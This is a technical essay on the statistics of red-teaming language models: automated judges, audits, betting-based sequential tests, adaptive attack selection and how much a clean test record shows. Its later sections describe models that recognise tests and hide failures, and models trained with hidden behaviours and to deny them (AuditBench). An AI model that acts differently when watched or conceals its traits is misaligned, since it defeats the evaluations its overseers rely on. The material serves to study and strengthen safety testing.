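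A second automated judge costs less than a human reviewer. Noumi and colleagues calculate that requiring both judges to flag a response raises the proportion of real flags from 14% to 57% in their example, where the second judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 10%. If the judges' errors are independent, the combined false positive rate is 30% × 10%, or 3%, which is still three times the limit in the running example. The gain can disappear if both judges come from the same model family, since such judges tend to make the same mistakes.

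Reviewing flags does not make a clearance valid, because nobody looks at the failures that the judge missed.

### Random audits of unflagged responses

To guard against a false clearance, people must also read some unflagged responses, chosen at random with known probabilities. Suppose they review every flagged response and a random 10% of the rest. A confirmed flag counts as one failure, and a failure found among the unflagged responses counts as ten, because each response sampled at 10% represents ten. The expected count per attempt then equals the true failure rate, however inaccurate the judge is.

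In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) prove that intervals based on random audits of responses stay valid at any stopping time. The testers may change the audit probabilities as they learn, provided every response has at least a fixed minimum chance of review and the tested model doesn't change. In 200 simulated campaigns with a check after every attempt, these intervals contained the true rate at every check in 99.5% of campaigns, compared with 53.5% for ordinary 95% intervals.

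The audit can require as many human labels as having no judge. If people label every response, they need at least 299 attempts without a failure to clear a model at evidence of 20 to 1. With a 10% audit, each hidden failure the audit finds would count as ten, so the bet on each attempt must be a tenth as large to keep the evidence from becoming negative. The test then needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and people read about 300 of them. To finish within the running example's 1,000 attempts, they would have to audit about 30% of the unflagged responses.

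A good judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by directing people to the responses whose labels are most uncertain. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this without assuming that the judge is unbiased. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbots, its method needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. A 1% limit requires a much narrower interval, although rare failures also vary less than preferences do. However, *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a proof that correcting a judge's labels with a random sample of human ones saves at most half the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

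### Moving the limit

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can test the flagged rate against a different limit and review nothing. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a flagged rate of

*f* + (*s* − *f*) × 1%,

or 1.89% for the judge in the example. An e-process against 1.89% has the usual 5% ceiling. The drawback is that false positives hide the difference between safe and unsafe models. The next table gives the approximate number of attempts needed to reach 20 to 1 when the true failure rate is 3%, assuming that the error rates are known exactly and the testers choose the best bet.

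| Judge | Limit on the flagged rate | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1% | 228 |
| Example above | 1.89% | 450 |
| Timm and colleagues | 3.0% | 920 |
| JADES, first dataset | 6.6% | 1,400 |
| Phrase-matching scorers | 30.6% | 8,900 |
| Maple and colleagues | 38.4% | 17,000 |

In practice, the team knows only a range for each error rate. It must then calculate the alarm limit from the highest plausible values of *s* and *f*, and the clearance limit from the lowest. If the sensitivity is between 80% and 95% and the false positive rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the alarm limit is 2.4% and the clearance limit is 1.3%. With the judge in the example, a model whose true failure rate is between about 0.3% and 1.6% will probably never get a verdict, however many attempts the testers make.

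Bounds on the judge's average error rates preserve the sequential guarantee when every attempt uses a freshly drawn prompt, but not when testers run a long block of chemistry prompts on which the judge's false positive rate is unusually high. The bounds can come from a separate human-labelled sample. If the chance that they are wrong is at most 2.5%, and the alarm requires evidence of 40 to 1, the total false alarm rate is at most 5%.

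The labelled sample must resemble the campaign. In a simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected every agent's score with the same two error rates, and the 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time. The judge can also change, for instance when a provider updates its underlying model. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses an e-process based on human labels to tell changes in the judge from changes in the tested system.

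In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate the judge's error rates from a small human-labelled sample and tighten the clearance limit to allow for sampling error. Their guarantee is for a single test with a fixed number of attempts, so it does not cover optional stopping. It also relies on a normal approximation, which they warn may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

They derive a condition for when this method detects safe models more often than the small human-labelled sample would alone. For a true rate of 0.5% and a limit of 1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity must have a false positive rate below about 0.22%. The judge in the example has a false positive rate of 1%, which is far too high. A team with that judge would do better to ignore its labels and run the test on the human labels alone.

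### Uncertainty about the judge in the posterior

The flagged-rate formula can also run backwards. Solving it for the true rate gives

*p* = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for automated judges. It recovers 0.5% from the flagged rate in the example. When failures are rare, it can also give impossible estimates, such as the −0.2% that eight flags in 1,000 attempts would produce.

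A Bayesian model avoids negative rates by giving *p*, *s* and *f* a prior each and updating them together. Suppose the judge flagged 10 of 1,000 responses that people had checked and found acceptable, and the testers know that its sensitivity is 90%. The judge then flags 16 of 1,000 attempts in the campaign, enough for an alarm if every flag were a failure. When the model accounts for the judge's errors, the posterior probability that the failure rate is above 1% is only about 20%.

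*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) made a similar correction by simulation. A language model had flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of British police incident logs. Correcting for the errors that human reviewers found lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with an interval from 3.7% to 6.5%.

Like the ordinary posterior, the posterior corrected for the judge's errors does not depend on the stopping rule, but it does not limit the false alarm rate. When the team calibrates its thresholds by simulation, it should therefore try several plausible pairs of error rates for the judge and set the thresholds for the worst pair. The result is most sensitive to the prior on the judge's false positive rate, which, according to *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), is also the limiting factor in medical surveys of rare conditions.

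## When the red team chooses its next attack from earlier results

Even with perfect labels, the failure count no longer gives a reliable estimate of the average failure rate once testers choose attacks based on earlier results. Suppose the pool contains ten equally common attack families. Nine succeed in 0.5% of attempts and the tenth in 5.5%, so the average failure rate is exactly at the 1% limit. The testers divide their first 200 attempts evenly, notice that the tenth family succeeds more often, and spend the other 800 on it. They should expect about 46 failures, a rate of 4.6%. Under the Beta(1, 69) prior, the posterior probability that the failure rate is above 1% would then be almost 100%. A team that switched later should expect fewer failures from the same model.

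The red-teaming system in *CART* (2026) uses each result to choose the next test. For every model that also had results from a fixed test set, the system found a higher failure rate than the fixed set did. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, cautions that a high success rate for adaptive attacks does not necessarily describe the risk to ordinary users.

Adaptive choice also distorts the estimated success rate of each attack family. Suppose the testers try a family that succeeds 5% of the time, and try it again only if the first attempt worked. The success rate they record averages 2.6%, because a first failure leaves the recorded rate at 0% with no second attempt to raise it. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that favouring the sources that look best makes their averages too low, while stopping on a good run or reporting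 the best-looking source makes them too high. When testers do all three, the averages can be too low or too high.

Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, in which a program sends another unusual inputs and builds new ones from those that had interesting effects. *STADS* (2018) found that the resulting bias was large early in a campaign and shrank as discoveries slowed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes adapting a correction from ecology that gives less weight to observations that were more likely to enter the sample. If a red team gives 55% of its attempts to its favourite family and 5% to each of the other nine, a failure in the favourite counts as 0.18 and any other failure counts as 2. The expected count per attempt is then 1% again. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* shows that betting tests can handle such data even if the probabilities change over time. But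 an expert who follows a hunch can't say how likely they were to try something else, so no such correction is possible.

The results can still show whether the model fails too often on *some* sizeable group of inputs.

### The model's hypothesis and the auditor's hypothesis

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, turn this question into two tests. Let *μ* be the distribution of inputs, so that *μ*(*S*) is the share of inputs in group *S*. Each acceptable response scores 1 and each failure scores 0, and *V*(*S*) is the average score on inputs drawn from *S*. Before each attempt *t*, the auditor (a person or a program) uses the earlier results to pick a group *S*_*t*, then draws an input from it. The user sets a target score *q*, a minimum share *ε* and a budget of *m* attempts.

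The model's hypothesis is that no sizeable group falls below the target:

*V*(*S*) ≥ *q* for every group *S* with *μ*(*S*) ≥ *ε*.

The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find such a group within the budget and stay on groups below the target from then on:

for some *τ* ≤ *m*, *V*(*S*_*t*) < *q* for every *t* ≥ *τ*.

With a limit of 1%, *q* is 0.99. Evidence against the model's hypothesis leads to an alarm, and evidence against the auditor's hypothesis means the model has passed this audit. At most one of the hypotheses can be true, and both can be false.

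| Situation | Model's hypothesis | Auditor's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| No weak group exists | True | False |
| A weak group exists and the auditor finds one in time | False | True |
| A weak group exists and the auditor misses it | False | False |

The model's hypothesis is much stricter than a limit on the average failure rate. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use the fact that the worst group with share *ε* consists of the inputs with the highest failure rates. Suppose the limit is 1%, and 1% of prompts always make a model fail while the rest never do. The average meets the limit, but the model fails on 20% of the prompts in a group that contains 5% of all prompts, including all the bad ones. If a model always responds to a prompt in the same way, the hypothesis with a 5% minimum share is true only if at most 0.05% of all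 prompts make it fail.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) points out that anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. The paper therefore considers only groups with simple definitions based on chosen attributes. A red team could define its groups by topic, language and attack family. The tests work in the same way, provided the auditor picks only from those groups.

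A Bayesian could give each family its own failure rate. The choice of attacks would not distort the posterior, for the same reason that a stopping rule does not. But the prior is harder to set. If ten families have independent Beta(1, 69) priors, the probability that at least one exceeds the limit starts at 99.9%, so a 95% rule would raise the alarm before the first attempt.

### Why adaptive choice does not add false alarms

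If the hypothesis about the model is true, every group the auditor may choose has a failure rate of at most 1%. The auditor draws each input at random from the chosen group, so the next attempt has at most a 1% chance of failing, whatever happened before. This is the exact condition for the 5% ceiling. The groups may have different failure rates, but none makes the bet on 3% favourable. By Ville's inequality, the ceiling therefore holds even when the auditor chooses attacks adaptively and stops whenever they like.

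In *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026) prove a general version for any finite number of data sources, such as different doses of a drug. If no source offers a favourable bet, switching between sources based on past results can't create one. They conclude that the difficulty is choosing sources so that evidence grows quickly when one of them has an effect. In the long run, their algorithm accumulates evidence as fast as if the tester had known the most informative source from the start.

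In the ten-family example, a team that moves to the tenth family will reach evidence of 20 to 1 after about 73 more attempts, by the growth formula for the bet on 3%. Reporting that the average failure rate is above 1% would then be a false alarm, but the team could correctly report that some group making up at least a tenth of the pool fails more than 1% of the time.

Red teams often break the requirement to draw prompts at random from a large enough group, for example by refining a prompt that nearly worked until it does. Suppose 0.05% of prompts always make the model fail and the rest never do. If a group must contain at least 5% of all prompts, the model fails exactly 1% of the time on the worst group, so the hypothesis that it fails at most 1% of the time on any group is true. But a search that homes in on the bad prompts gets a failure on every attempt, and three failures in a row give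 evidence of 27 to 1 against that true hypothesis.

The same problem arises when a person or a language model writes the test inputs instead of drawing them from existing data. Zhou and colleagues advise testers to describe such an audit in terms of how they produced the inputs. An alarm then shows that a weak group exists, though its share of real inputs may be smaller than *ε*.

### Bets that learn and bets that start late

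Zhou and colleagues compare four e-processes for the model's hypothesis.

| Name | Failure rate the bet assumes | Start of betting |
|---|---|---|
| LR | Fixed in advance | First attempt |
| LR-UI | Estimated from earlier results | First attempt |
| SR-LR | Fixed in advance | Money divided among many starting points |
| SR-LR-UI | Estimated from earlier results | Money divided among many starting points |

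LR is the likelihood ratio from Wald's test, which here compares a score of *q* − *δ* with the target *q*. With *q* at 0.99 and the gap *δ* at 0.02, this is the bet on a 3% failure rate. LR-UI replaces *q* − *δ* with an estimate based on earlier attempts. In the experiments, the estimate is a weighted average of several candidate scores below *q*, and a candidate gains weight when a bet on it would have made money.

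An auditor may need many attempts to find a weak group, and a gambler who bets throughout that time loses money. The two SR methods, named after the statisticians Shiryaev and Roberts, come from changepoint detection, which looks for the moment when a process changes. The gambler divides the first dollar among accounts that start betting at different times. If *E*_*j*:*t* is the evidence from attempts *j* to *t* alone, the total is

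*w*_1 *E*_1:*t* + *w*_2 *E*_2:*t* + … + *w*_*t* *E*_*t*:*t*,

where the weights *w*_*j* are fixed in advance and add up to 1 over all possible starting points. Like the total for accounts that bet on different failure rates, this is an e-process.

Suppose a red team sees no failures in its first 300 attempts and then finds a family that fails 3% of the time. A dollar bet on 3% from the start has by then shrunk to about 0.2 cents, and by the growth formula it would need about 690 more attempts to reach $20. If the team had instead put 10 cents into each of ten accounts starting 100 attempts apart, the account that opens at attempt 301 would still have its 10 cents and would need only about 400. But a team that finds the weak family immediately would also need about 400 attempts with the split bet, instead of 228 with the single bet.

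### When a model passes the audit

Testing the auditor's hypothesis is harder because it concerns what the auditor will find later. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test that limits wrongful passes to 5% can correctly pass a model more than 5% of the time before attempt *m*. This is because, until then, a strategy that is about to find a weak group can produce exactly the same results as one that never will.

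Their test therefore excludes the results before attempt *m*. From then on, it bets that the groups the auditor chooses have scores above *q*. The budget sets when this test begins, and the auditor can keep learning afterwards. With a 1% limit, a pass takes at least 299 clean attempts from that point, even with the most favourable bet. Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger *m* for high-risk uses and rare failures. If the aim is to protect a typical user from encountering a failure by accident, *m* can match the number of cases such a user would try.

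The two tests run at the same time, each with a threshold of 20 to 1. The hypotheses cannot both be true, so the probability of rejecting a true one is at most 5%, even without a correction for running two tests.

But neither this ceiling nor any other part of the procedure limits how often a developer clears a flawed model, which is the mistake that matters most for a release. If a weak auditor passes a flawed model, both hypotheses are false and the test is correct to reject the auditor's. The test has therefore made no error, even if the developer wrongly treats the pass as a clearance.

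### Experiments with simulated and real systems

Zhou and colleagues first simulated an AI system answering the 448 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA benchmark. They gave each combination of subject and level its own probability of a correct answer. The target score was 85%, and the minimum share was 5%. Biology and physics always met the target, and chemistry had four versions.

| Weakness in chemistry | Probability of a correct answer |
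|---|---|
| Large | 25% to 40% |
| Medium | 50% to 75% |
| Small | 60% to 77% |
| None | 92% to 96% |

Each method ran 100 times per version, with at most 250 questions per run and *m* set to 40. The adaptive auditor did not know the subjects. After every answer, it retrained a set of small neural networks to predict how well the system would do on each question. If the lowest 5% of predicted scores were below the target, it sampled from those questions. Otherwise, it explored the half of the questions most likely to reveal a weakness.

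The researchers compared this auditor with two that followed a plan fixed in advance. One spread its questions evenly over the known subgroups. The other used 30 extra questions to decide where to look and did not update its plan after that. A third comparison auditor was given the weak group from the start, to show the best performance possible.

The adaptive auditors detected weak groups much more often than the two fixed plans, which often passed a flawed system. SR-LR-UI was the most powerful of the four adaptive tests. Estimating the failure rate generally helped. Dividing the money among starting points helped when combined with such an estimate but made little difference with a fixed rate. The auditor that knew the weak group needed as few as 15 to 25 questions.

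When the system had no weak group, no method raised a false alarm in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The chemistry scores were also well above the target, so the simulation did not test the ceiling on false alarms in the hardest case, where every group is exactly at the target. Adaptive auditors took longer than the fixed plans to pass a sound system because they kept choosing the questions it did worst on.

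The second experiment used a real system that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the worst category. Eleven categories fell below the target of 83%. In 40 repetitions with up to 400 comparisons each, SR-LR-UI was again the most powerful adaptive test and needed the fewest comparisons. Its auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often without being given their scores. The rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

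This experiment could not measure false alarms because the model's hypothesis, in its full form, was already false before the audit began. The system's answers were on record, and the 12% that disagreed with the experts formed a group more than twice the minimum size with a score of zero.

About 20 observations can be enough to reach a conclusion because the target was far below 100% and the weaknesses were large. Suppose the system fails 37.5% of questions in the weak group, two and a half times the 15% that the target allows. The best bet then reaches 20 to 1 after about 20 questions. With a 1% limit, a group that fails 2.5% of the time takes about 370 attempts, and about 20 are enough only if the group fails 10% of the time. Both counts for the 1% limit assume that the auditor has already found the weak group.

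### From a passed audit to a robust model

Zhou and colleagues give a condition under which passing the audit would show that the model has no weak group. They call a strategy asymptotically consistent if the scores of the groups it selects converge to a value below *q* whenever some group with a share of at least *ε* scores below *q*. If the strategy is consistent and *m* grows without limit, the auditor's hypothesis is false exactly when the model's hypothesis is true.

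The proof has two steps.

1. If the auditor's hypothesis is true, the auditor eventually selects a group below the target. Such a group therefore exists, and the model's hypothesis is false.
2. If the model's hypothesis is false, a weak group exists. By the definition of consistency, the auditor ends up on groups below the target, so the auditor's hypothesis is true.

The first step holds for any auditor, but the second assumes what a developer would most like to know. The theorem therefore replaces a question about the model with one about the auditor, and Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming general robustness when the auditor is weak.

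They list several strategies that can meet the condition. An auditor can sample at random and fit a model of where failures occur, use active learning to choose informative cases, or use a bandit algorithm, which keeps testing the groups that might be the worst. But these guarantees apply only with unlimited data. Suppose a weak group makes up 5% of the pool and fails 3% of the time. Random sampling would find one of its failures every 667 attempts on average, so a team that made all 1,000 attempts at random would have a 22% chance of seeing none. Typically it would see one or two, which would be hard to distinguish from scattered failures in other groups.

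If the groups form a short list, the team can test each one. With ten attack families, detecting a 3% failure rate in any of them would take roughly 228 attempts per family, or about 2,300 in total. This is more than twice the budget in the running example, but feasible for many automated campaigns.

Longer lists are harder to search because a weakness may appear only when certain attributes occur together. Kearns and colleagues describe a classifier that gives a positive result only to black men and white women. It treats men and women equally, and black and white people equally, yet no black woman gets a positive result. A model could similarly fail only when a particular language and topic occur together. With *d* yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^*d* combinations to search. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, even for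 simple groups, though standard machine-learning methods often succeed in practice. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that the search remains hard for groups defined by a linear cutoff, even when the data follow a Gaussian distribution.

Developers can measure an auditor's strength by testing it on models with known weaknesses. Kaur calls this a positive control. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid confessing it. An investigator program based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second model to generate varied prompts.

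Even the best version therefore missed the behaviour in 42% of runs. Results also depended on how the models had acquired the behaviour: with the best tool, the success rate reached 86.6% on one set of models trained on documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models trained on example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when the training against confession was stronger. Naming a hidden trait is a different task from finding a group with a high failure rate, and newer investigators may do better. Still, a detection rate measured on one kind of planted weakness may not apply to weaknesses that arise naturally.

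A high success rate does not show that an auditor is consistent. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. An attacker can reach a high rate with a few reliable methods. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* noted that earlier automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a comparison in which a search that only pursued what had worked succeeded more often than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

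Using several different auditors may help. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 automated attacks on one deliberately vulnerable computer system. The most reliable model fully compromised the system in 85% of runs but overlooked routes that involved more than one service. Another model succeeded in only 56% but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining experts' knowledge, which helps when data are scarce, with automated exploration that eventually covers everything. They tested only automated auditors, so it is still unknown how well mixed teams of people and programs would do.

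### Failures below the minimum group size

Even a perfect auditor would certify only groups with a share of at least *ε*. With a 1% failure limit and *ε* set to 5%, a model can pass even if one prompt in 2,000 always makes it fail. A million similar prompts a day would then produce 500 failures. Lowering *ε* to 1% reduces the number of tolerated failures to 100, but the auditor must then find much smaller groups.

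Li and colleagues suggest basing the minimum on the smallest group that the developer wants to protect. In their data on the blood thinner warfarin, the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the total. If no group is an obvious choice, they recommend reporting the smallest share at which the worst group's performance is still acceptable.

A type of prompt that ordinary users almost never write can make up all of an attacker's prompts, so a group's share of ordinary inputs is a poor guide to its importance for deliberate misuse. The developer would need to measure each group's share of real attacks, which also changes as attackers learn. Kaur found that the prompts in two common safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts might resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows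 of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

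## Stopping after few or no failures

A safe model fails rarely or never during a campaign, so the prior has its greatest influence on clearances. If the first *n* attempts are all clean, a Beta(1, *b*) prior gives a posterior probability of

0.99^(*n* + *b*)

that the failure rate is above 1%. This falls to 5% when *n* + *b* reaches 299. The Beta(1, 99) prior therefore clears the model after 200 clean attempts, Beta(1, 69) after 230, and the flat prior Beta(1, 1) after 298. In effect, *b* is a number of clean attempts that the testers never made.

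An exact test of fixed size uses no prior. For a failure-rate limit of 1%, it needs 299 clean attempts, because a model at that limit has just under a 5% chance of producing that many in a row. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the matching upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean attempts. At 95% confidence, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 0.3% after 1,000 attempts.

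The table shows how many attempts each method needs for a clearance if some of them fail.

| Failures | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(1, 69) | Beta(1, 1) | Exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 230 | 298 | 299 |
| 1 | 374 | 404 | 472 | 473 |
| 2 | 529 | 559 | 627 | 628 |
| 3 | 674 | 704 | 772 | 773 |

The flat prior causes many early false alarms, but it is almost as strict as the exact test for clearances because it adds the equivalent of only one clean attempt to the model's record.

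### The false clearance rate

If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the first 200 attempts produce no failures in 13% of campaigns, and the Beta(1, 99) rule wrongly clears the model in all of these. It also clears some models later, after one or more failures. If testers check the rule after every attempt, it wrongly clears the model by attempt 1,000 in about 25% of campaigns at this failure rate, compared with about 20% for the Beta(1, 69) rule.

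The exact test keeps false clearances to 5% only if the testers choose one row of the table in advance. Testers who plan 299 attempts, extend the campaign to 473 after a failure, and keep moving down the table in this way will wrongly clear a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit about 12% of the time.

With a 1% limit, no rule can guarantee a 5% false clearance rate and also clear a model after 200 clean attempts, because a model at the limit produces that record too often. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) prove a general lower bound on the average number of clean attempts needed in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, and it also covers adaptive and randomised rules. For a single kind of attempt, the bound at this limit is 298.1. A team that clears a model after 200 clean attempts is therefore relying partly on its prior.

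A Bayesian team can keep its prior and require more certainty. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) proves that tightening the threshold can bring the worst-case error of any Bayesian audit of a two-candidate election below any chosen level. In the running example with the Beta(1, 99) prior, raising the clearance threshold from 95% to 99% moves the earliest clearance from 200 to 360 clean attempts and reduces false clearances at the limit from about 25% to just over 5%.

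### An e-process for clearance

An e-process can limit false clearances without a calibrated threshold. The hypothesis is now that every attempt has at least a 1% chance of failing, given the earlier results. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a hypothesis of the same form for automatic control systems.

Suppose the gambler bets that the failure rate is 0.2%. A clean attempt multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and a failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the true rate is *r*, the expected multiplier is

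0.2*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.998/0.99.

The expected value of each multiplier is 1 at *r* = 1% and lower at any higher rate, so the product of the multipliers is an e-process. By Ville's inequality, if a model's failure rate is at or above the 1% limit, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 to 1.

Without a failure, the evidence reaches 20 to 1 after

ln 20 / ln(0.998/0.99) = 372.2,

or 373 attempts. A failure divides the evidence by 5, and it takes about 200 clean attempts to make up for that. The model therefore needs 574 attempts with one failure, 775 with two and 976 with three.

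The fastest bet puts all the money on "clean". Each clean attempt then multiplies the money by 1/0.99, so it reaches 20 times the starting amount after 299 clean attempts, the same number as in the exact test. But the first failure leaves the gambler with nothing to bet, so no later result can reverse the loss. *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024) calls this "statistical bankruptcy".

The next table gives each bet's chance of clearing a model within 1,000 attempts.

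| True failure rate | All on "clean" | Bet on 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 4.5% |

The all-or-nothing bet needs 74 fewer attempts than the bet on 0.2% when a model never fails, but it fails to clear a quarter of models with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. The bet on 0.2% is the better default unless even one failure would be unacceptable. It is still weak for models near the limit, because its evidence grows on average only if the true rate is below about 0.5%.

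Election auditors face a similar choice when they sample ballots to confirm a reported result. *COBRA* (Spertus, 2023) shows that the best bets depend on the true rate of errors in the voting records, which the auditors do not know. A red team can hedge by splitting its stake equally between the two bets. It then clears a model after 326 attempts with no failures, or after 660 with one.

### How much a clean record shows

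Kaur asks how strongly a clean record favours a safe model over an unsafe one. Let *p* be the unsafe failure rate and *rp* the safer rate, where *r* is between 0 and 1. After *n* independent clean attempts, the evidence for the safer rate is

((1 − *rp*)/(1 − *p*))^*n*.

To reach evidence of *E* to 1, the testers need

*n* ≥ ln *E* / ln((1 − *rp*)/(1 − *p*)), or approximately ln *E* / (*p*(1 − *r*)).

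The two bets above are special cases, with *r* equal to 0 and 0.2. It takes 595 attempts without a failure to favor a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by 20 to 1.

Kaur calculates how the requirement grows as the failure rate falls. In the last two columns of this table, the safer rate is half the unsafe one.

| Unsafe failure rate | Clean attempts for a false clearance rate below 5% | For evidence of 10 to 1 | For evidence of 100 to 1 |
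|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Seven of the eight safety test suites that Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts, enough for a run with no failures to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at the 5% significance level. None of the eight is large enough to rule out a rate of 0.1%. For example, a model that fails once in a thousand attempts on average has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench.

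Solving the formula for *p* gives the lowest failure rate that a test of at most *N* attempts can usefully rule out:

*p*_min ≈ ln *E* / (*N*(1 − *r*)).

Kaur puts this boundary at about 0.0014% for 100,000 attempts and a requirement of 2 to 1. Below that rate, a clean record cannot double the odds that the model has the safer rate, and Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence. The boundary for the same comparison is 0.6% in the running example, which has 1,000 attempts and requires evidence of 20 to 1.

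Better sampling can lower the boundary. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) studies rare mistakes on school maths problems using importance sampling, which draws failure-prone inputs more often and gives each less weight. It estimated that one model failed on 0.0254% of the problems generated from one template. The method saves the most effort when failures are concentrated in a few kinds of input, but a red team that has never seen a failure may not know which inputs to favour.

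### A clean record against a single failure

A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean record, depending on the rates under comparison. One failure in *n* attempts is about 1/*r* times as favourable to the unsafe rate as a clean record of the same length. Kaur finds that the two results are equally strong, in opposite directions, when

*p* ≈ ln(1/*r*) / (2*n*(1 − *r*)).

With 520 prompts and a safer rate of half the unsafe one, a clean record and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is 0.133%. At lower unsafe rates, the single failure is stronger evidence. For example, at an unsafe rate of 0.1%, a clean record favours the safer rate by 1.3 to 1, and one failure favours the unsafe rate by 1.5 to 1.

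Kaur also reports that at a 1% rate, a clean record provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the safer model. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 attempts, so even one failure is surprisingly few. A single failure favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by 6.8 to 1, compared with 13.7 to 1 for a clean record. A rule that denies clearance after any failure would therefore reject a model even when the evidence favours it being safe.

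The calculation applies to an average failure rate. If the question is whether anyone can make the model produce a particular dangerous output, one reproducible failure is nearly conclusive, and finding no failures is only weak evidence that it can't be done.

### Discrimination and attack success

Kaur extends the formula to adaptive campaigns by treating each whole campaign as one trial. Suppose a campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds shift towards safety by

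(1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9 to 1.

About 4,400 prompts without a failure give a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 in favor of a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. If two independent campaigns each find no failures and give this ratio, their combined ratio is 81 to 1.

A second type of campaign succeeds just as often against unsafe models but also succeeds against 85% of safe ones. When it finds nothing, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of only 1.5, and even five such results raise them by a factor of only 7.6. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make an unsuccessful campaign reassuring, because the reassurance depends on how much more often the attack succeeds against unsafe models than against safe ones.

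These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. Developers can measure the first with a positive control. Measuring the second requires models they already know are acceptable, and Kaur considers it harder to estimate. A developer who knows only an upper bound on the second rate can use that bound, which understates the evidence from an unsuccessful campaign.

### Dependent attempts and models that detect tests

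All these calculations assume approximately independent attempts. Shared prompts or methods make a clean record weaker evidence of safety.

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test creates a more serious kind of dependence. Suppose a model recognises four fifths of the attempts as tests and never fails in those. A failure rate of 1% during the campaign then corresponds to 5% in real use, so 299 clean attempts rule out a failure rate of 5% in real use, but not 1%.

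If the model might recognise the whole campaign as a test, more attempts may never provide enough evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model would recognise the campaign and produce no failures. An unsafe model then has at least a 10% chance of producing a clean record, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety can never exceed 10 to 1, however long the record is. Kaur uses information theory to argue similarly that if a single decision by the model determines its behaviour throughout the evaluation, that decision limits how much information all the tests together can provide. Kaur adds that testers who estimate their detection rate using a reference model that does not hide its failures would overestimate their chance of catching one that does.

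### Tasks with several steps

A red team that sees no failures in single attempts may also underestimate what an attacker could achieve over many. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study dangerous tasks that an AI agent must complete in several steps, such as acquiring resources and setting up its own infrastructure. Evaluators often test each step separately, from a prepared starting point.

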